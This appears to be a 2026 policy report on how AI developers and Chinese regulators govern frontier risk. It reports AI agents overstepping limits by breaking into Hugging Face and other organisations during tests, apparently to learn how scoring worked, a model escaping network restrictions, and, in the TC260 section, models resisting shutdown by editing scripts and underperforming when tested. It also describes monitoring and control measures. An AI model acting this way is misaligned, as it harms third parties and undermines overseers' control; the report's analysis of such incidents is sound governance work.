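Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not learn until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. They were pursuing a good result in a way that nobody had authorised, which didn't require any hostility toward Hugging Face.

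OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let work resume case by case. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

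In the same post, OpenAI acknowledges that it had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or other use of models with tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

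The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation a run needs. OpenAI also acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements. These burdens help explain why a developer racing its competitors might not have taken such precautions earlier, though OpenAI doesn't give that as its reason.

### A Critical model goes on sale

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. The company had written in its framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, it still described the update as a future step.

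The framework also required OpenAI to halt development if it had not specified Critical-level safeguards. By 18 August OpenAI had set stricter security and monitoring requirements for Astra. It allowed training and tests that met them to proceed, but kept a significant number of other workloads paused. This satisfied the rule only if the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI alone judged whether they did.

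OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The company said it had significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and a small group of testers got the full tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, even when the work was unrelated to cybersecurity.

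OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, so releasing one did not in itself break the framework.

### Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's second pause

Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. It halted outside cyber evaluations and announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) likens the decision to OpenAI's. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if its guardrails were followed.

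Despite OpenAI's first round of repairs, a model in training got past the company's network restrictions on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarises a policy statement OpenAI published in November. The Associated Press had linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

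OpenAI then decided against releasing a finished product. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also covers the decision.

OpenAI now requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough, and expects them to slow its releases. It has also built a control room that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, though someone at OpenAI still has to decide to give that order.

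Anthropic slowed down again at the end of November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Did self-governance restrain them?

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that companies can voluntarily put safety ahead of speed. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and gave up a planned release before the model could harm customers. The training pauses also took time and money that a company interested only in speed would not have spent. Neither company has cited a law or official order that forced it to stop.

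The summer pauses are weaker evidence. OpenAI extended its monitoring only after its agents attacked another company, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its own part in it. OpenAI then chose how long to pause and what would count as fixed. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra six days later. By 20 September, another model had escaped its restrictions. OpenAI caught this escape sooner, which suggests it had learned from July, but the escape also suggests it had resumed too early.

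The companies' restraint seems to have come more from their leaders than from their written frameworks. OpenAI imposed its first restrictions before it had any evidence that Astra might be Critical, and an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face falls far below its definition of severe harm. Anthropic's policy allowed it to pause over the summer but did not require it to. Because the restraint was mostly discretionary, host countries cannot count on it next time, particularly if a less cautious competitor is ahead.

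The pauses can also be interpreted more hopefully, since the two companies paused within weeks of each other and publicised it. Mutual caution lasts only if each developer can see that the other is being cautious, and a public pause makes this at least partly visible. But outsiders learned about these pauses mainly from the companies, sometimes weeks later.

### Embedded evaluators and calls for regulation

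In September Amodei proposed that developers host embedded evaluators, independent examiners who have the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The White House has since encouraged similar steps in a voluntary accord with the industry, and a committee in Australia has proposed embedded evaluators there.

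*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators by November. An embedded evaluator could have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover every run, whereas an outsider given a finished model for a few days could not have. But access alone doesn't give an evaluator the power to stop a run or to tell a foreign government about a problem. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time.

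He also wants legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. He considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He argues instead that a careful company can lead others to be more careful. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

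Mowshowitz doubts that this is a good trade. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and that even the best of those practices are inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can influence others without leading. If so, setting an example is a weaker reason to stay in the lead.

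According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November, calling for limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as safety improves. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, starting with proof that people could monitor the system well enough. OpenAI said that shared rules would keep cautious companies from suffering a commercial disadvantage, and noted that it had lost ground to competitors because of its September pause.

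Both companies are therefore asking for rules that also bind their rivals, which they cannot create alone. They could benefit from rules modelled on their own practices, so legislators have reason to examine the details. But the companies' argument is hard to reconcile with the view that self-governance is enough.

### What governments in the region have agreed

Anthropic has made safety agreements with two governments in the region. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute on methods for evaluating AI. In 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Australian government, agreeing to share findings about its models' capabilities and risks and to take part in joint evaluations with Australia's AI Safety Institute. Such memoranda generally record intentions and are not enforceable in court. They can give an institute information earlier,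 but they do not give it the authority to delay a release.

OpenAI's agreements in the region have mostly concerned investment, adoption and skills. Its October 2025 memorandum with South Korea's science ministry was about building data centres outside the Seoul area. The same month, it agreed to work with Japan's Digital Agency on AI tools for civil servants. In India it joined the government's IndiaAI Mission to offer AI training, and in Singapore it agreed to help the national programme AI Singapore develop datasets for the region's languages. These agreements give governments a working relationship with OpenAI, but testing frontier models for severe risk is not their main purpose. In Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal and the company was slow to disclose it, which showed the country how much prompt warning matters.

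Early access to the strongest models has favoured organisations in the United States, the companies' home country. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix security flaws, and all the launch partners it named were American. Foreign users can also lose access abruptly, as they did in June when the US government barred them from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

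Agencies without early access have to rely on what the developer publishes. ThaiCERT, Thailand's cybersecurity response team, issued the alert *Preparing for Impact* (2026) on 4 September, the day after Astra's release. The alert told technology organisations to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks, and based the warning on OpenAI's own rating of the model.

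## The safety commitments of China's AI companies

China's AI developers began with a joint safety pledge, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own policy. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, organised the pledge, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, announced it. In 2026 some developers made further commitments individually, and in December DeepSeek set conditions for releasing its strongest models.

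### The six commitments beside the Seoul text

China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contains six promises. Most have at least a partial counterpart in the Seoul commitments.

| Chinese commitment | What the companies promise | Closest Seoul clause |
|---|---|---|
| I. Organisation | Put a leader and a specialist team in charge of safety, define risk baselines, take suitable precautions with open-source releases | VI (responsibility), and II (thresholds) in part |
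| II. Testing | Have experts attack each model before release or update, and check its reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law | I (risk assessment) |
| III. Data | Detect corrupted training data, encrypt operational data and control who can use it | None |
| IV. Infrastructure | Probe hardware and software for weaknesses and prepare for security incidents | III (securing unreleased weights) in part |
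| V. Transparency | Disclose safety measures and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks | VII (public reporting) |
| VI. Research | Study risks in new areas such as agents and robots, and share the findings | V (better methods) |

The baselines in Commitment I come closest to a risk threshold. Companies promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but they don't say how much risk would be too much or what they would do if a model exceeded a baseline. They also don't promise to withhold a dangerous model or to publish a framework by a set date. Suppose a signatory finds that its new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. The six commitments would not prevent the company from releasing the model, since it would have kept Commitment II by testing and could largely keep Commitment V by warning the public.

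Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because some of the wording is identical. He suggests red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The Chinese text is stronger on data and infrastructure, and mentions open-source releases, which matter more to Chinese developers than to most of their American rivals.

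Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments, so they still have to deliver the thresholds they promised in Seoul. Moonshot AI was not among the first seventeen signatories in China.

### What the companies disclosed

In July 2025, seven months after the signing, DeepSeek and other major companies described on a CAICT website how they had carried out the commitments. The companies published these self-reports through the organisations that had arranged the pledge, and the commitments give outsiders no right to inspect company records.

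AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the commitments reappeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month in a slightly expanded form, with a little more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. The article called DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from this second round. A critic called that account highly misleading, arguing that the new document was the alliance's plan for follow-up work and that companies had not signed it because it described tasks they had yet to do.

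DeepSeek's absence would be significant if its peers had signed and it had refused, but neither side of the dispute offers evidence that it refused. The critic also notes that DeepSeek had only just reported on the original pledge. DeepSeek's later conduct is a better guide to its position than its absence from the list of signatories.

Outsiders can more easily check whether companies publish safety results for particular models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that 31 of the models had a published safety result that researchers could match to the model, and only nine had one by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models. It also found that no major Chinese developer had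 released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

These figures don't show that companies broke the pledge. The count starts three years before the signing, and companies may have tested in private. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American developers. Seven of the nine developers had signed, directly or through a subsidiary, but Commitment V doesn't explicitly require them to publish test results. A company could therefore describe its safety procedures, publish no test scores and still claim to have complied.

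Several people in China's AI industry offered another explanation at the 2026 Shanghai conference, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). They argued that American restrictions on advanced chips leave developers with fewer resources for testing. A chip shortage could well limit how much a company tests, but publishing existing results takes almost no resources.

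### The Shanghai framework

A more demanding Chinese standard came from outside the large companies. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed institute that trains its own models, and Concordia AI is a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore. AI Frontiers considered the framework and its accompanying tests a significant step forward for risk evaluation in China.

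The framework distinguishes red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, from yellow lines, which are concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. Evaluators identify these scenarios by considering, in combination, the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible.

For example, the red line might be a long blackout across a city. The threat source could be a criminal gang, the capability could be finding and exploiting flaws in industrial software, and the environment could be a power company whose controls are reachable from the internet. A model with that capability poses much less risk if only vetted security staff can use it, because that removes the gang as a threat source.

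The framework then places the model in a zone for each risk. In the green zone, a developer can release the model routinely and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, it must strengthen its safeguards and control who uses the model. In the red zone, it must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough. The first published tests put no model in the red zone.

The framework's red zone includes an instruction to stop, which the seventeen companies left out of their pledge. But the laboratory appears unable to impose it on anyone else. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or other developers, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be judging its competitors.

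### Cyber risk and company conduct in 2026

Chinese developers took more visible precautions once their models became good at hacking. On 14 August 2026, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, said it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access under a tiered programme while Z.ai tested and strengthened its controls. The company had trained the model for this skill by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

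*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the two-week hold with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models. The hold gives partners time to look for flaws and repair some before attackers have the same tool, but it does little for a hospital that takes months to update its software. Z.ai published the model's scores on two cybersecurity tests, CyberGym and ExploitBench, which gave outsiders some evidence of the danger.

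Other companies reduced the dangerous ability itself. Alibaba and Tencent released advanced models with weaker offensive cyber skills, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Moonshot curbed cyber offence in Kimi, as Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* noted on 29 October. Reducing an ability may protect people for longer than delaying a release, because everyone who downloads the model gets the weaker version. A skilled user might still train the ability back in.

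Two weeks earlier, the newsletter had covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Commitment I calls for this kind of structure, though a safety department is of limited use if it can't delay a product. The same issue discussed DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing what its developers intended. METR found that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, which suggests why such work matters.

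### DeepSeek's conditions for release

DeepSeek had a poor reputation for testing. After it released V3.2, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argued that the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but that this was no reason to skip safety tests. A later model might cross a dangerous threshold, the article warned, and be released before anyone noticed.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy for managing severe risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company assigns a model one of three levels separately for each area. A model that is average overall but excellent at hacking can therefore face the strictest conditions.

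| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Compare the risk with DeepSeek's red lines, add mitigations and get approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | As for L2, and document a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines |

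Before releasing weights, DeepSeek also tests the model without the filters and detection used in its online service, as an outsider could run it. If the company can't show a sufficient margin at L3, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit the dangerous ability, according to Inc. Russia. DeepSeek might still offer the model through its own website, because it assesses that service separately.

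The levels depend on what other developers have released. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a cyber test and the best model of any kind scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is at L2. If a competitor then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is as dangerous as before.

DeepSeek's approach makes some sense, because attackers who already have the competitor's model gain little from a slightly weaker one. However, it lets every developer that uses it accept as much risk as the most permissive developer does, and the first to accept more raises the limit for the others. Anthropic's policy is more cautious about a similar argument and requires extra approval when a Risk Report relies mainly on it.

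DeepSeek's policy still goes well beyond the 2024 pledge. METR lists capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment among the common elements of frontier safety policies, and DeepSeek now has a version of both, at least for its weights. The company acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. *DeepSeek首次划定AI安全红线，以后顶尖模型都不能随便开源了吗？* (数码风物志, 2026) reports that the company's ethics committee has at least seven members, from teams including management, security, law and product, and can invite outside experts when needed. DeepSeek therefore sets the red lines, measures how close its models are to them and decides whether the margin is sufficient. In early December the policy was only days old and had not yet led the company to close any model.

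### Why released weights are hard to control

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious accounts, ban users and fix a weakness the day someone finds it. Most of these protections sit outside the model, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them, on computers the developer cannot monitor.

Safety training remains in a model's weights after release, but users can undo it by training the model further on examples of the behaviour it is supposed to refuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that nobody can contain a model after release, and recommends opening models in stages, and only when there is credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks.

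Withdrawing the file doesn't solve the problem either. After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, researchers discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but Transformer notes that it remained in circulation.

In the blackout example, a developer that publishes the model's weights gives up control over who uses the model and where, so it can reduce the risk only by limiting the model's abilities before release. Power companies and other possible targets can still improve their own defences. According to tech360.tv, DeepSeek has advised developers who build services on open models to adopt risk controls comparable to its own. Attackers have no reason to follow this advice, even if careful businesses do.

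### The Chinese debate over open weights

Chinese developers argue that open models help defenders. Security teams can inspect and adapt them and run them on their own machines. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did this with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful for the forensic work. This is a real advantage, but the example shows only that defenders need capable models, which a developer could also provide through vetted access.

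DeepSeek's policy makes a broader case for open weights, crediting them with speeding up research, making models more transparent and letting organisations keep sensitive data on their own premises. Users who can run a model locally also keep it if the supplier fails or cuts off service. That argument will carry weight in countries that lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overnight in June.

Openness has also suited China's position as a challenger. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that many Chinese developers started by building on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. By autumn 2026, roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says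 that open weights also spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries and widen the market for Chinese chips.

Companies have commercial reasons both to open their models and to keep them closed. A free model brings publicity to a little-known developer, but it is expensive to train and others can sell access to it. In The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, technicians at Moonshot said that their research team favoured openness while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. ByteDance opens only some of its models.

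The safety objections also have support inside China, where a standards body associated with the internet regulator warned that open-sourcing foundation models could spread their flaws to applications built on them. Officials still let developers publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium believes a major security incident could change their minds. The model responsible could already be on thousands of computers by then.

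### How far this is self-governance

The state was involved in the 2024 pledge from the start, through the ministry behind both the alliance and CAICT, so companies had good reason to sign whatever they thought of the contents. The government has also invested in DeepSeek. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists the government among the institutions that together put 30 billion yuan into a 2026 funding round, although the founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept full voting control.

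State backing could make the pledge stronger than a purely private one, since a company that ignored it might offend a ministry with influence over its business. But the commitments set no penalty, and the ministry has other priorities. According to AI Frontiers, Beijing puts frontier safety behind development and growth. If officials privately excused a company, the public would have no obvious way of knowing.

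The Chinese state has been much more insistent about content than about severe risks. Graylin and colleagues found that regulators still concentrate on information security and on keeping politically sensitive material out of AI answers. They also report that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. Developers that do so will put most of their safety effort into what officials check, and officials have checked severe risks much less than content.

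The companies seem to have had real discretion over how to handle those risks. Leaders of Chinese AI companies told Graylin and colleagues in July that the government was not pressing them to close their weights, although the press reported that officials were considering limiting exports of advanced models. Z.ai set the length of its own hold, and DeepSeek wrote its own red lines. They may have been anticipating government action, since a national standards committee warned in September that powerful models could bypass safeguards and resist being shut down.

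The 2024 pledge is therefore better described as state-sponsored than as independent self-governance, while the 2026 release decisions look more like the companies' own. Those decisions matter more to other countries in the region, but DeepSeek's policy gives those countries' governments no say in them and requires the company to document the evidence for its safety margin only internally.

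## China's state rules for the same companies

The companies behind China's safety pledges also answer to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Before offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China, a company must assess the service and file it with the CAC. These binding rules deal mainly with the chatbot's answers and the data used to produce them. Officials have addressed severe misuse and loss of control mostly through guidance, although export controls proposed in October 2026 would cover some dangerous abilities.

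### Filing a chatbot

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there.

A developer that wants to launch a chatbot using a model it has trained must first assess the service, or hire an outside firm to assess it, against a standard from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. It then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials there can test the model before they pass the file to the national CAC. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the company can launch. A business that builds an app on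 another company's filed model goes through a simpler local registration.

The regulator can delay a launch by not accepting a company's filing, so filing involves more than sending in a form. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the industry as already grappling with strict content controls and a licensing regime. Separate rules from 2022 also require the company to file details of its algorithm.

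Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. Chatbot operators must put a visible label on content that might mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users what they find. Users can ask for a file without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

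If the chatbot produces illegal content after launch, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. This is a form of incident reporting, but it would not cover an agent that escaped from a test environment unless the agent also produced illegal content.

The Interim Measures rely on existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information for penalties. Where those laws provide no penalty, officials can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to fix the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

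### What the tests cover

TC260's 2024 version of the standard lists 31 risks in five groups. They include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of intellectual property, infringement of personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A national standard, GB/T 45654, succeeded it in November 2025. The 2024 version set these minimum tests:

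| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the listed risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last row prevents a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. The model fails if it refuses more than 15 of the 300 legitimate questions.

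These pass marks are better suited to controlling content than to managing severe risk. A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. A regulator might tolerate that error rate for insults or biased remarks, but a single answer that helps someone make a biological weapon could be catastrophic. A developer may well include weapons questions among those the model should refuse, but they would test only whether the chatbot declines to help, not whether the model could help once someone removed its safeguards.

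The 2024 document also advised providers, without setting a test, to pay attention to longer-term risks, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

The filing duty applies to public services, so as the rules are worded, a company can train a model and test it internally without filing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a Chinese filing rule would not have prevented a similar accident at a company in Beijing.

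### Amended and draft laws

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the revision as mainly a policy signal. The revision created no new binding obligations for AI developers and did not directly address risks such as the use of AI in cyberattacks.

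The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations of the law to 10 million yuan. Because the Interim Measures use this law's penalties, a chatbot provider could face the higher fines, but only for breaking duties it already had.

Concordia AI sees the amendment as part of a broader strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law. Chinese scholars have drafted several versions of one. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed requiring developers to get a permit for any AI product on a list of risky types. Another group of legal scholars proposed extra duties for "critical AI". Concordia AI discussed the experts' drafts again in its newsletter of 15 October 2026. Developers don't have to follow the drafts unless the legislature adopts them.

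### TC260's safety frameworks

TC260 deals with severe risk more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) likens the first version to a declaration of goals and principles. TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026.

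Every version of the AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, so developers can ignore it without breaking the law. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drew up version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies, to build consensus on AI safety and improve people's ability to respond to risks. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry described the contents of version 3.0 as recommendations.

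In Version 2.0, TC260 noted that training data may include basic knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some systems can also retrieve more from outside sources. It warned that extremists could use such systems to design, make and use these weapons (quoted in People's Daily, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in this version about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

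TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more concrete about loss of control. It describes models that take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. It gives three examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others deliberately did worse once they detected a test. Others broke out of an isolated environment and into real external systems to improve their scores. This last example closely matches the attack on Hugging Face. The committee also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may be unable to foresee or control how fast or in what direction this proceeds.

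TC260 treats open-weight models fairly even-handedly. It lists the risk that users can remove an open model's safeguards, but also the risk that a closed model's developer sets the safeguards alone, often by opaque rules that outsiders struggle to audit. Where it discusses these risks, it does not recommend that developers stop publishing weights.

OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a South Korean commentary, finds that version 3.0 covers the catastrophic risks debated in the US Congress and adds many others, including threats to ideological security and the loss of cultural diversity. TC260 also lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut China off from chips and software. A developer working through this list could spend much of its effort on matters that have little to do with severe risk.

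TC260 has separate guidelines for developing, deploying, running and using models. It also sorts risks into five grades, based on how advanced the AI is and where and how widely people use it. An agent that books hotel rooms for one small company would therefore rank lower than an equally capable agent that runs power stations across a province.

OhmyNews compares the proposed controls on agents to the way a company manages its staff. An organisation would give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person would approve high-risk actions. When the organisation retires an agent, it would cancel the agent's credentials and shut down any processes still running. These are practical precautions against an agent that exceeds its authority, but they depend on the agent not finding a way around its permissions.

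### From warnings to a mandatory standard

In China, guidance can become binding through national standards, some of which are mandatory. According to OhmyNews, the framework leads to national standards, then to rules for particular industries, and finally to each company's own procedures.

The clearest case so far concerns agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that the policy calls for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and for users to keep the final decision. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which will not be binding until the government adopts it. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, said the standard would be the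 first of its kind in the world.

Senior officials' warnings became more specific over the same months. In July Xi Jinping called for better measures "to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research group that wants governments to coordinate on AI risk, chose its quotations to show that China is willing to do so. DigiChina's *Forum* describes the speech as Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically, but expresses doubt that China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' worries about how models pursue goals.

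On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass their test environments and attack real systems. Concordia AI's newsletter of 10 September reported that the regulator had also flagged AI's biological risks. Neither statement created a duty for developers, but they show what the CAC is worried about, and the filing process gives it an obvious way to act.

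### Export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. They would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The ministries asked for comments by 15 November, and the licensing rules were still a proposal when Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) appeared five days later.

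One part took effect immediately and requires exporters to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad. The requirement also covers transfers that had already begun. Akin notes that the range of activities companies must register is still unsettled.

The proposed export bans include AI that writes malicious code, evades detection and can attack critical infrastructure. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* also includes escaping from sandboxes (sealed test environments) and self-replication in its summary of this category. This proposed ban is the closest the Chinese state has come to a red line for dangerous capabilities, but companies could still develop the technology as long as they didn't export it.

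Exporting the core technology of the largest or best models, including their weights, would require a licence. A model qualifies if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the compute threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed the parameter threshold. Many Chinese models use only a small part of their network for each task, so they can have many parameters without needing as much computation to train.

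The parameter count is easier to game, since a developer could stop at 1.9 trillion. The ranking test is vaguer because the ministries do not name a ranking organisation. The test's measures include safety, so a model could need a licence because it scores unusually well on safety.

How a company supplies the model also matters. The table summarises the commerce ministry's answers, as published by ITHome, and Akin's account of them.

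| How foreign users get a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Online, through an app, website or programming interface | No licence |
| Company installs it on infrastructure abroad | Licence needed |
| Company installs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Company publishes the weights | Automatic licence may be available |
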